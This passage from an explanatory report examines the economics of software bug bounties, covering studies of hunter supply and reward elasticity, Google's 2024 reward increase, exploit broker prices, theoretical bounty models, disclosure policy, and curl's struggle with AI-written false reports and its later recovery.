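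A programme therefore needs a supply of new people. Maillart and colleagues found that the number of bugs grew as the number of hunters to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. This may be partly because large products with many flaws attract more hunters. Maillart and colleagues recommend putting resources into recruiting newcomers rather than keeping people who have already done well. They are wary of Uber's plan to find security experts to hire through its programme, because hunters who don't expect a job might lose interest.

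A new programme may draw some of its researchers from existing ones. In Maillart and colleagues' simplest regression, each new programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at each existing programme. If new programmes cause that fall, one developer's bounty reduces what others learn from theirs, and bounties increase total learning by less than any single programme's results suggest.

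Sridhar and Ng, who had data on both private and public HackerOne programmes, found no statistically significant effect of this kind. They argued that companies may open programmes because existing ones are doing well, which would bias a simple regression. So they used the number of recent data breaches to predict when new programmes would open, reasoning that news of breaches pushes companies to sign up. Their estimate was still slightly negative, but much too imprecise to show whether there is an effect. They also warned that the platforms could run out of skilled hunters if they grew large enough.

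### Google's reward increase of July 2024

Comparing programmes that pay different amounts is a poor way to learn how the size of a bounty affects the number of reports, because the programmes differ in many other ways. Walshe and Simpson found that a programme's average bounty explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in the number of reports. A sharp change in one programme's bounties is more informative, and Google made such a change in July 2024.

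Google's main bounty programme had kept roughly the same rewards since 2013. It then more than tripled the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems, from $31,337 to $101,010, but left rewards in the lowest tier unchanged. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, used the company's internal records to compare the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July to December 2024.

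Their data for the main programme cover 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 researchers, including those from a Cloud programme that Google split off from it in October 2024. For comparison, they used two Google programmes whose reward tables did not change, one for open-source software and one for abuse of Google's products. Together, these two received 367 vulnerabilities from 199 researchers. They removed duplicates and excluded vulnerabilities found through grants and special events.

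In the main programme, the average number of vulnerabilities rose from 35.4 a month to 48.3, an increase of about 13 a month (95 per cent confidence interval 3.9 to 22.0), or 37 per cent. In the comparison programmes, the average rose from 14.9 to 16.5, or 11 per cent.

A rise like this could simply continue an earlier trend, so Wang and colleagues fitted one line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts afterwards, and looked for a jump or a change of slope between them. They estimated that the count jumped by 13.1 vulnerabilities a month (interval −2.5 to 28.6) and that its monthly growth increased by 3.7 vulnerabilities (interval −0.6 to 8.0).

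Both intervals include zero, so the study doesn't firmly establish that higher rewards raised the total. It may have missed an effect, because a serious flaw can take months to find. The results of extra effort in July might not appear until the autumn, and six months of data leave little chance of detecting them. However, the overall increase disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed all Cloud flaws, which had made up about 40 per cent of the total before the split. The launch of the Cloud programme, rather than higher rewards, may have caused some of the increase. Alternatively, a large grant that December may have drawn the best hunters away from the rest of the main programme and hidden a real increase there.

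### The effect on serious flaws

The results are stronger for the finds that Google most wanted, which Wang and colleagues identified using three measures. A flaw's "tier" depends on which system it affects, and Tier 0 covers the systems where a flaw could have global impact. Severity describes what an attack could do. Google's reviewers label exceptionally good reports "high merit".

They also calculated the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in flaws reported for each one per cent change in reward. An elasticity of 0.2 means that doubling the reward brings in about 15 per cent more reported flaws.

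| Kind of find | Finds a month before | Finds a month after | Elasticity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vulnerabilities | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65) |
| Comparison programmes, all vulnerabilities | 14.9 | 16.5 | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

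For Tier 0 flaws, both the jump and the change in slope were statistically significant. High-merit reports showed a significant change in slope but no immediate jump, as one would expect if good work takes time. Wang and colleagues also found a rise in both categories when they excluded Cloud flaws. High- and critical-severity flaws became more common too, but the fitted lines gave no firm evidence of a break in July.

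The elasticity of 7.24 is imprecise because it rests on few finds. The monthly averages correspond to about six Tier 0 finds in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. A few more or fewer finds before the increase would greatly change the percentage, which is why the interval runs from 2 to 32. The estimate also depends on how one measures large percentage changes. Using logarithms, which treat a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall as changes of equal size, gives an elasticity of about 2.9 for Tier 0 and 0.3 for all vulnerabilities. The supply of Tier 0 finds still looks much more responsive than the total.

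Another difficulty is that Wang and colleagues measured the reward by what Google paid on average, not by what it offered. The average payment in the main programme rose from $1,507 to $4,175, partly because hunters were finding more valuable flaws. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76 per cent even though the reward tables stayed the same. When Google raised the main programme's rewards, it also replaced the table's column for applications that could let an attacker take over a Google account with one for Tier 0 systems and flaws with global impact. Some of the growth in Tier 0 finds might therefore come from the relabelling. That would not explain the rise in high-merit reports, which reviewers label by quality.

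The averages also give a rough cost for the additional finds. Google's monthly payments for these flaws rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in finds, each additional vulnerability cost about $11,500, nearly three times the average payment, because Google was also paying more for flaws that researchers would have reported anyway. For Tier 0 alone, each additional find cost about $17,600, only slightly more than the average Tier 0 payment of $16,600. Google had been receiving so few reports of these flaws that nearly all of the extra money went to new ones.

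### Veterans and newcomers

Higher rewards could work by getting existing hunters to change what they look for, or by attracting new ones. Wang and colleagues classed everyone who had sent the programme a report before the increase as a veteran. Veterans found fewer flaws in total after the increase, which is normal as people leave or run out of ideas, but they found more Tier 0 flaws and wrote more high-merit reports. The higher rewards seem to have redirected their effort towards harder targets. The share of finds in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications, fell by about half.

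Much of the growth in the total came from a fairly small group of newcomers who were unusually productive in their first six months. Not many more newcomers joined than usual, and most never found a valid flaw. Very few hunters moved over from the comparison programmes, so Google was not simply shifting people between its own programmes. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the productive newcomers had stopped hunting for other companies. If they had, Google's gain would again overstate the gain to everyone.

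This fits with Maillart and colleagues' advice to recruit new people, although Google benefited from attracting a few very good ones. Finds are similarly concentrated on HackerOne, where Walshe and Simpson calculated that the five most productive people had submitted almost 10 per cent of all vulnerability reports.

The numbers of vulnerabilities and successful newcomers in the main programme kept growing in 2025, according to Wang and colleagues' counts, which run to September of that year. Finds in the comparison programmes also rose, partly because Google had added AI products to their targets. Hunters were using AI tools by then, and other companies had raised their own rewards, so it is hard to say how much of the growth was still due to the July 2024 reward increase. Tier 0 and high-merit finds in the main programme tapered off later in 2025, possibly because hunters had found most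 of the accessible ones in late 2024.

### How a weak response and a strong one can both be right

Sridhar and Ng had already estimated a low elasticity for HackerOne, between 0.1 and 0.2. Using data on more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020, they related the number of valid reports a programme received each month to the logarithm of its average bounty. In their main results, doubling the bounty went with about half a report more each month, compared with the four that a typical programme received. Sridhar and Ng, one of whom worked for HackerOne, took this as good news for companies that can't pay much, and concluded that hunters care largely about experience, reputation or doing good.

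Google's figure of 0.21 for all vulnerabilities is close to Sridhar and Ng's. The two studies differ mainly because Sridhar and Ng had no measure of severity, and a count gives trivial and critical flaws equal weight. If a higher bounty led hunters to find five fewer trivial flaws and two more critical ones, the count would fall by three and the bounty would look counterproductive. Even the tenfold rise in Tier 0 finds at Google started from such a low level that it contributed only about 8 percentage points to the 37 per cent growth in the total.

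A low elasticity is also weak evidence of why hunters work. The lone hunter in the earlier example cares only about money, yet doubling the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 raised the chance of a find by only about 18 per cent, because the lower reward already paid for most of the useful searching. The same increase can have a larger effect when a flaw is harder to find. If the flaw takes 400 hours to find on average instead of 100, nobody looks for it at $25,000, but at $50,000 a hunter starts and has a 17 per cent chance of finding it before giving up.

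HackerOne's managers told Sridhar and Ng that inexperienced hunters want exposure and care little about price, while the best hunters have other ways to earn money and respond more to price. Google's results are consistent with this, since its increase in bounties attracted a small number of very productive newcomers and moved veterans to better-paid targets.

Sridhar and Ng think their estimate is probably too low. Serious flaws earn larger bounties and are harder to find, so a month's average bounty may be high because researchers found only a few difficult flaws. HackerOne has also found that bounties rise as programmes age, which is when reports become scarcer. Sridhar and Ng adjusted statistically for reverse causation in the number of new programmes and in the time companies take to resolve reports, but not in the bounty itself. Google's sudden increase in rewards avoids part of this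 problem, but it is a single increase by one very large company whose rewards were already far above HackerOne's median of $367.

### Harm avoided and flaws still unfound

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Sridhar and Ng measured how much harm the additional finds prevented. An additional Tier 0 find at Google cost about $17,600 in rewards. Hunters rediscover one another's finds roughly one time in ten. If the chance that an attacker would otherwise have used the flaw was also one in ten, the payment was worthwhile as long as an attack would have done more than $176,000 of damage. An attack using a flaw with global impact would easily do more than that. For a minor flaw that only a patient specialist would notice, the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand, and the damage small.

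Wang and colleagues also leave open whether Google's own engineers would have found the same serious flaws, which they call a major question for later research. If the engineers would have found a flaw a week later, the bounty added one week of protection.

The number of flaws that remain is just as uncertain. Finds may rise because hunters are searching harder or because the software contains more flaws, and they may fall because the product is safer or because hunters have moved on. In Sridhar and Ng's data, older programmes received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than younger ones. Either reason for a fall could explain that gap, as well as the decline in Tier 0 finds at Google in 2025.

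Atefi and colleagues' yearly figures for Chromium show that duplicates fell from about 21 per cent of reports in 2012 to 13 per cent in 2021, while the number of original reports almost doubled. If hunters were using up a fixed stock of flaws, they should have run into one another's finds more and more often. New code was probably adding flaws about as fast as people removed the old ones. But quicker repairs would also reduce duplicates, and the records don't include the hours hunters spent looking, so the figures cannot show whether the remaining risk went up or down.

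## Can finders and developers trust each other, and does the news get used?

A hunter cannot prove that a flaw is worth paying for without explaining it. Once the developer has the explanation, it can repair the flaw whether or not it pays. The developer also decides whether the report qualifies. According to *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), the hunter is typically paid last, after the repair. If the developer rejects the report, the hunter gets nothing and cannot take the information back.

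Hunters stop searching sooner when they doubt they will be paid. In the running example, a hunter who expects the developer to refuse half of all valid claims values a $50,000 bounty at $25,000 and gives up after 139 hours instead of 220.

The same arithmetic gives the developer a reason to pay. Once hunters know that it refuses half of their valid claims, its $50,000 offer attracts no more searching than a $25,000 offer that it always pays. Refusing is profitable only until hunters find out, so it matters whether they can tell each other how their claims were handled. A commenter on Schneier's blog post *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025) complained that they often can't. If hunters may not discuss their reports, they can't check a developer's claim that a flaw was a duplicate or out of scope.

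### Making payment more predictable

A published reward table gives hunters something to hold the developer to, but the price still depends on the flaw's severity, which the developer grades. In November 2025, Apple introduced a system called Target Flags to make grading depend less on judgement. Its operating systems contain markers, or flags, that an attacker can reach only by gaining a particular ability, such as running code they choose. Each flag corresponds to a reward, and Apple's software can check whether the hunter captured it. Apple then pays in an upcoming payment cycle, without waiting for a fix. The flags don't show whether somebody else reported the flaw earlier, and they cover only some kinds of attack.

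Platforms such as HackerOne can help too, because they deal with many developers and can set common standards. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Maturity Framework* sets developers a target of three business days for a first reply from a person. Platforms also mediate disputes, but they generally can't overrule a developer's final decision.

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad, Elazari and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting factors, and interviewed 24. Hunters rated slow or missing replies as the biggest of 16 challenges, followed by disappointing decisions, such as a lower reward than expected. Legal threats ranked second from last. The ratings imply that a hunter would call slow replies a bigger problem than legal threats about 82 per cent of the time.

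Sixteen of the 24 interviewees remembered disagreeing with a developer's assessment, usually about severity, duplicates, whether the flaw counted at all, or permission to publish. Five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying. One described developers who asked for more information, repaired the flaw, lowered its severity rating and then stopped answering. Eight interviewees had negative opinions of mediation and five had positive ones. Four thought the platforms favoured the companies that pay them.

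These are hunters' own accounts, and some interviewees also blamed hunters for unclear reports. The interviews can't establish how often developers cheat, but they do show that distrust can keep flaws hidden. Two hunters said they might not report a possible flaw if they expected an argument about scope, and another said that frustration with a programme made exploiting the flaws more attractive.

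Legal threats may rank low in the survey because active hunters avoid the dangerous programmes, and the survey did not reach people who had stayed away altogether. Sixteen interviewees considered it risky to work without a safe harbour, which is a developer's promise not to take legal action against hunters who follow its rules. Six would not join a programme that lacked one, and eight recalled legal action against hunters. Rahul Telang, who co-developed the model in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, told Daly (2024) that a safe harbour can't protect a hunter from complaints by third parties or from the laws of other countries.

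### What other buyers pay

A hunter may be able to sell a flaw to someone other than the developer. Exploit brokers buy working methods of attack, known as exploits, and resell them, often to governments. Criminals also buy exploits, to use or resell. These buyers need the flaw to stay open, so they pay for secrecy and use, whereas a bounty pays for the chance to repair it. ForkLog reports that brokers do not tell the developer about the flaws they buy, and that this exclusivity lets them offer far more than ordinary bounties.

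The highest prices are for chains of exploits that work together to take over a phone. The table combines figures from Apple, ForkLog, SecurityWeek and *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026).

| Buyer | What it buys | Price | Offer or payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Chain that needs no action by the phone's owner | $2 million, or more than $5 million with bonuses | Offer |
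| Google | Five-flaw Android chain, 2022 | $605,000 | Payment |
| Crowdfense, a broker | Chain that needs no action by the phone's owner | Up to $7 million for iPhones and $5 million for Android | Offer |
| Operation Zero, a Russian broker | Full iPhone or Android chain | Up to $20 million | Offer |
| FBI | Access to one iPhone after the San Bernardino shooting | $900,000 | Payment |

Brokers' offers are a poor guide to what they pay. One of the few known payments went to Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor who stole eight exploits and sold them to Operation Zero. SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* puts the price at $1.3 million, or about $160,000 per exploit, less than 1 per cent of the broker's top offer. The comparison isn't exact, because the exploits were components of attacks and not necessarily complete chains. Ellis (2026) argues in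 *What Is a Bug Worth?* that much of the confusion about prices comes from mixing up a defect, a building block for an attack, a full chain and lasting access to a target. Many bounties pay for the defect alone, and finding one takes much less work than building a reliable weapon.

A legal buyer can also compete at a lower price because selling to the wrong people is dangerous. Williams received an 87-month prison sentence, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner in February 2026. Williams's crime was stealing from an employer, though, and selling one's own discovery to a broker isn't automatically illegal.

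A reliable bounty can be worth more to a hunter than a larger offer from a criminal. Suppose a criminal offers $1 million for an exploit, but there is a one-in-five chance that the criminal takes it and never pays, and a one-in-ten chance of a prosecution that the hunter would pay $5 million to avoid. The offer is then worth $300,000 on average, less than a reliable bounty of $350,000. A bounty can also bring public credit and job offers. These advantages matter less when a hunter can sell lawfully to a friendly government.

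*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models this choice by sorting hackers according to what they would gain from misusing a flaw. Some would gain so little that they search only if there is a bounty. Others would attack without a bounty but would take a large enough reward instead, and a third group would gain too much from attacking to switch. Raising the reward wins over more potential attackers, but the developer must then pay the higher reward to harmless hackers too. It may therefore set the reward too low to win over people whose attacks would cost it much more. Uber once paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, when the top listed reward in its public programme was $10,000.

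Bounties could also encourage an employee to plant a flaw and have a friend report it, or a hunter to hoard a flaw until the reward goes up. There seems to be little evidence of either. The nearest example is the Williams case, in which an insider sold stolen exploits to a broker rather than claiming a bounty. Hoarding is risky because another hunter may report the flaw first. If there is a one-in-ten chance of that, waiting pays only if the hunter expects the reward to rise by more than 11 per cent. When Apple announced higher rewards in 2025, it promised to judge new reports under both the old and the new rules and pay the larger amount, so nobody had a reason to wait for the new rules.

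### Setting a bounty when criminals are searching too

Gal-Or and colleagues model how a developer sets bounties when criminals are also searching for flaws. Expert hunters can find severe or minor flaws, less skilled hunters can find only minor ones, and criminals look only for severe ones. The developer chooses a release date and a bounty for each kind of flaw, and then the hunters and criminals decide how hard to search. A later release leaves fewer flaws in the product but reduces the developer's sales.

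The danger of a minor flaw is that a user will run into it. The earlier rule, that the best bounty is half the developer's expected loss, follows from how hunters respond. In the model, doubling the bounty for a minor flaw also doubles the number of reports, so the developer pays four times as much in total. Raising the bounty beyond half the expected loss costs the developer more than it saves.

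For severe flaws, Gal-Or and colleagues concentrate on the case where experts ignore the minor ones. The best bounty is then

$$R_s=\frac12\left(D+\frac{c_w}{c_b}W-r\right)-\frac{(n+m)(n+m-1)}{2mK}\,c_w$$

Here $D$ is the developer's loss if a criminal finds the flaw first, $W$ is the criminal's gain, and $r$ is what the find is worth to a hunter's reputation. There are $n$ experts and $m$ criminals, whose search costs are set by $c_w$ and $c_b$ respectively. $K$ is the probability that a severe flaw remains at release. The bounty rises with the developer's loss and with the criminal's gain, because a criminal with more to win searches harder. The last term reduces the bounty when searching is expensive or the product probably has no severe flaw.

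Suppose there are two experts and two criminals, each of whom would spend $25,000 to search at full intensity ($c_w=c_b=\$50{,}000$). There is an even chance of a severe flaw. A criminal who finds it gains $300,000 and costs the developer $1 million, while an expert who finds it gains $50,000 worth of reputation. The best bounty, $325,000, lowers the chance that a criminal is first to find an existing flaw from 71 to 44 per cent.

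In the formula, each additional dollar's worth of reputation lets the developer cut the bounty by 50 cents. But in Akgul and colleagues' results, hunters ranked reputation ninth out of ten benefits of their work. Experts may care more about it than the average hunter does, but a developer that offered them reputation instead of money could be disappointed.

Gal-Or and colleagues also calculate how many experts a developer should invite to a private programme. The best number is always smaller than the number of criminals, and is about five when there are ten criminals. Extra experts discourage one another, like the searchers in *Crowdsearch*. But the model treats experts as interchangeable. If each runs out of ideas quickly, as Maillart and colleagues' data suggested, a larger group would be worth more than the formula implies.

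### Does a bounty let developers test less?

With a bounty in place, the developer may release its product sooner. Suppose the developer in the example could test for another month, which would lower the chance of a severe flaw from 50 to 40 per cent. Its best bounty would then also fall, to $250,000. The table shows its expected losses from attacks plus the bounties it pays.

| | Release now | Test for another month |
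|---|---|---|
| **Without a bounty** | | |
| Developer's expected cost | $354,000 | $267,000 |
| Chance that a criminal exploits a severe flaw | 35% | 27% |
| **With the best bounty** | | |
| Developer's expected cost | $310,000 | $250,000 |
| Chance that a criminal exploits a severe flaw | 22% | 20% |

The additional month of testing saves the developer about $87,000 without a bounty but only $60,000 with one. If the delay would cost $75,000 in sales, the developer tests for another month without a bounty but releases the product immediately with one. The model therefore supports the worry that bounties reduce testing. Customers are still better off with the bounty in this example, because a criminal exploits a severe flaw in 22 per cent of cases instead of 27, but they would be even better off if the developer offered the bounty and also tested for the additional month.

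The numbers are calculated as if a reported flaw does no harm, but criminals can find it before the developer repairs it. Gal-Or and colleagues say that slow repairs or a flood of poor reports can weaken or reverse the case for early release. They present earlier release as a result of their basic model, not as a prediction for every company, and recommend bounties as an addition to strong internal testing.

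In the model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a developer that introduces a bounty puts less effort into finding flaws itself, and the most determined attackers may try harder, but overall security still improves. The developer keeps looking partly because it avoids paying a bounty for each flaw its own staff find. However, the model assumes that the developer suffers the full loss from an attack. A developer whose customers bear most of the loss has less reason to keep testing.

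Neither model includes data on how much developers test before and after they start a bounty. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* reports that major breaches at large IT firms and other companies with bounties fell from nine in 2019 to eight in 2020, while those at firms without bounties rose from 71 to 97. A drop of one breach is too small to mean much, and firms that offer bounties probably differ from the rest in other ways. Developers can also use bounties to find flaws before release. Apple, for instance, pays a bonus for flaws in test versions of its software because it can then repair them before most customers are exposed.

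### After the hunter has been paid

Offering bounties does not oblige a developer to repair flaws quickly. In 2015 United Airlines took six months to repair a critical flaw that a hunter had reported to its bounty programme, according to a Computerworld article cited in *How to Make My Bug Bounty Cost-Effective?*. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) describes many vendors as reluctant to acknowledge and repair reported flaws. Systems like Apple's, which pay before the repair, spare hunters from waiting for their money during such delays, but once paid, hunters have no further financial stake in the repair.

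A finder who hasn't promised secrecy can threaten to publish. Schneier argues that private reporting became possible only because publication was the norm, and that it remains a good idea only while publication is a threat. A bounty that requires secrecy removes that threat. Telang told Daly that such a bounty lets developers "buy silence" from people who would otherwise publish what they found.

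Much of a bounty's value can come from keeping experts quiet. In the example above, releasing the product now with a bounty saves the developer about $44,000. If an expert would otherwise publish the flaw without warning, and this would cost the developer a fifth as much as an attack, the saving rises to $73,000, about two-fifths of which comes from preventing publication.

How long finders must stay quiet depends on the programme. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, private programmes impose strict non-disclosure by default, and finders who intend to publish anything should not take part. binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026) compares five platforms against independent standards for coordinated disclosure, which set deadlines. HackerOne has a 30-day default for disclosure, but developers can opt out. binreaper objects that, on most platforms, developers face no consequences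 for leaving a flaw unrepaired, while the finder must still keep quiet.

Private bounty programmes can stop a report from arriving. *Your Secrets Need a VDP, Not Just a Bug Bounty* describes how a team at GitGuardian once tried to report a flaw through a company's ordinary contact channels. The company directed them to a bounty programme that they couldn't enter without an invitation. A public address for reports, with or without a reward, would have given them a way to submit it.

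### Whether anyone else learns

Publishing a flaw lets other firms that use the same component check for it, and gives hunters a reason to look for it in those firms' products. Eighteen of Akgul and colleagues' 24 interviewees studied published reports, and four said they could sometimes find a published flaw again in another company's product. One said that everyone takes the method from a report and tries to earn a bounty with it elsewhere. One published flaw can therefore lead to several repairs, with a different developer paying for each.

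Hunters value published reports but put little pressure on developers to allow publication. They rated access to these reports as the third most useful feature of a platform, but ranked restrictions on publishing only 14th among 16 challenges. This is another form of free-riding, since hunters want to read other people's reports but will still work for a developer that publishes none. Developers can therefore keep reports secret without losing many hunters.

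Telang and Hydari (2025) call for mandatory disclosure standards and stronger government oversight in *Balancing Secrecy and Transparency in Bug Bounty Programs*. They argue that secrecy can delay repairs, hide the quality of software and leave users unaware of risks. Customers can't reward developers for making safer products if they can't tell which products are safer. Gal-Or and colleagues cite earlier findings that public disclosure led developers to release repairs sooner, and that publicly ranking organisations with poor security reduced their negligence. These findings support the case for disclosure, though neither comes from a bounty programme.

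Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Attackers can exploit a flaw that is published before a repair exists, and many users take time to install a repair once it is out. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024) found that the volunteers who maintain open-source software highly value keeping reports confidential until a repair is ready. These reasons don't justify permanent silence, which mostly protects the developer's reputation.

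A disclosure rule could still make developers less willing to look for flaws. In the earlier example of publicity, bad news cost the firm 5, and testing left it 1 worse off. If the firm could repair the flaw and give customers time to update before the news came out, that cost might fall to 3. The firm would then gain 1 from testing, and other firms would still learn of the flaw. It would also help if the rule covered every serious flaw, however the developer learned of it, because a rule that covered only bounty reports would give developers a reason not to offer bounties.

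Gal-Or and colleagues similarly propose time limits on secrecy, with few details released before a repair and more afterwards. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, began testing a version of this in 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw to the developer, it publicly announces that it has done so. Other firms that use the software then know to expect a repair, but so do attackers.

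## What happens when reports become cheap to write but stay costly to check?

Before a developer can repair a flaw or tell anyone about it, somebody on its staff has to find out whether the report is true. The simple model of a hunter's search set that cost to zero. Suppose instead that checking a report costs $T$, and that a share $q$ of reports, the confirmed rate, describe a real vulnerability. If each real one is worth $V$ to the developer, after it has paid the reward and made the repair, the programme gains only when

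$$qV>T$$

A real flaw must therefore be worth more than $T/q$, the cost of the checks needed to find one. The developer checks about seven reports for each real flaw at a confirmed rate of 15 per cent, and 20 at a rate of 5 per cent.

Figures published by the open-source project curl make it possible to estimate how many hours those checks take. curl is a free program and software library that moves data over the internet, and most phones, cars and televisions contain it. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members, for perhaps half an hour each and sometimes for as long as three hours. If an average of three and a half people spend half an hour each, a report takes 1.75 staff hours. Finding one real flaw then takes just under 12 staff hours of checking if 15 per cent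 of reports are confirmed, and 35 if 5 per cent are. If everyone needed three hours per report, the figures would be 70 and 210.

At $50 an hour, the hunter's rate in the earlier example, 35 hours of checking costs $1,750. That is more than the average reward for a curl flaw, which was $1,220 when Stenberg published *curl bug-bounty stats*. Some of the people checking reports had perhaps three hours a week to give to curl, so one difficult report could use up a volunteer's time for the week.

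### curl's bounty, from start to finish

curl opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. By the time it closed, at the end of January 2026, it had paid hunters more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. An outside fund supplied the rewards for much of that time, so the project's main expense was its own staff's attention.

This was worthwhile for the first few years. By January 2024 the project had received 415 reports, of which 64 described real vulnerabilities and another 77 described ordinary bugs or something similar. The rest were wrong, but Stenberg found them quick to recognise.

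Language models made false reports harder to spot. Stenberg could dismiss a crude one in a minute or two. On 28 December 2023, a hunter with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The report was in good English and included details and a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the overflow. He asked where it was, got a series of confused answers and closed the report that afternoon.

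In the first half of 2025 only about 5 per cent of reports were genuine. Stenberg classed about 20 per cent as "AI slop", meaning model-written text that nobody had properly checked. This slop alone couldn't explain the fall, since discarding all of it would have raised the confirmed rate only from 5 to just over 6 per cent. Stenberg suspected that many of the other bad reports also came from AI but were harder to recognise. He also thought that hunters might have found the easy flaws in the first five years.

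Real finds kept arriving, though. The total rose from 81 in mid-July 2025 to 87 at the end of January 2026, a pace of about 11 a year, compared with an average of about 13 over the bounty's whole life. The numbers are small, but false reports seem mainly to have increased the checking needed to find each real one, rather than driving the real ones out.

When curl stopped paying for reports, it also stopped taking them through HackerOne and asked people to use GitHub, where it keeps its code. The number of reports dropped sharply. But GitHub emailed the full text of each report, which could then leak, and gave the team no way to publish rejected reports. On 1 March 2026 the project went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

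Reports then came faster than ever, at one every 20 hours by Stenberg's count in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, one of his weekly emails. The share of reports that were confirmed had also recovered, to 15 or 16 per cent, according to his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Almost every report now showed signs of AI use, and most were very good. By mid-March, no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*.

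The table applies the estimate of 1.75 hours to all three periods. That probably overstates the time needed early on, when false reports were easy to reject.

| Period | Reward | Reports a week | Confirmed rate | Hours of checking per real flaw | Hours of checking a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to end of 2023 | Yes | 1.7 | 15% | 11 | 3 |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | 2 | 5% | 35 | 3.5 |
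| April 2026 | No | 8.4 | 15–16% | 11 | 15 |

Even if the share of reports that are confirmed stays the same, more reports mean more work. In 2026 curl had to check no more reports to find each real flaw than before the trouble started, but so many arrived that the team was close to exhaustion. Each real flaw also created work after the check, because somebody had to write a fix, work out which versions were affected and draft a public advisory. In *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, Stenberg described apologising to contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes. The project refused all reports in July to give its maintainers a rest.

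Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. That is nearly as many as it had rewarded in almost seven years, although the 81 include flaws that AI companies found in their own scans. Nearly all of the 81 were of low or medium severity. Stenberg complained that AI tools kept finding combinations of settings that no real user would choose. If $V$ is close to zero for such a flaw, checking even an accurate report of it is a loss.

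### Why the reports got worse and then better

When the curl project closed its bounty, it blamed the rewards for giving people "too strong incentives" to find and make up problems, according to the notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. But curl had been offering rewards since 2019, and for five years the share of reports confirmed stayed around 15 per cent.

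In between, the cost of writing a report fell. Someone who cares only about the money will send a report if the reward, multiplied by the chance of getting it, exceeds the cost of writing the report. Suppose a convincing report used to take two hours of work, worth $100. With an average reward of $1,220, it was worth sending only if it had at least an 8 per cent chance of success. If a model can write the same report for $1, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. The rewards may have become a problem only when writing reports stopped taking much effort.

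Even so, the combination of money and language models did not bring a surge of reports to every project. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that pay bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the last four quarters of curl's bounty, the number of reports to curl rose sharply, while the numbers for the other projects stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. Stenberg still suspected that money was a large part of the explanation, but he wasn't sure why curl fared worse.

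Better tools are the most likely reason for the recovery. In December 2025, while curl was still paying bounties, AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities that curl was about to publish, according to *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. When Stenberg asked other maintainers on social media in April 2026, people from 27 more projects said they were seeing the same trend. One of those projects was Firefox, which pays bounties, so a project did not have to stop paying to get good reports. The poll was informal, and maintainers who hadn't seen the trend may not have answered.

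Reports fell in February 2026, when curl both stopped paying for them and moved to GitHub, so it is hard to say which change mattered. But the change of platform explains little, because curl later received good reports through the same platform that had carried the bad ones in 2025.

Google's experience suggests that money still draws false reports even when good tools are available. Since 2022 Google has run a bounty for the open-source software it releases, such as the programming language Go. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in those products. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, as Markovic reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). By then curl's unpaid reports had been good for seven months. The two programmes differ too much for this to be a clean test, but the contrast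 is what one would expect if a reward attracts people who send whatever a model gives them. Better tools probably explain most of curl's good reports in 2026, and the end of payments probably explains some of the drop in bad ones.

Google has paused only part of its open-source bounty. The bounty still covers some other problems, such as insecure settings in Google's code repositories, and hunters can report some product flaws to its Cloud programme. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Also in 2026, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private programme, and Intel stopped paying bounties.

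### Google lowers its prices, then raises some

In 2025 Google awarded just over $3.7 million to more than 100 people for flaws in Chrome, and the top earner received $811,000, SecurityWeek reported. Google kept paying for Chrome flaws in spring 2026, but it reduced the basic reward to $500 and cut some others to about a tenth of their previous level, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. It also raised the top Android reward to $1.5 million, for a lasting attack on a Pixel phone's security chip that works without any action by the owner. Google expected its total payments to rise.

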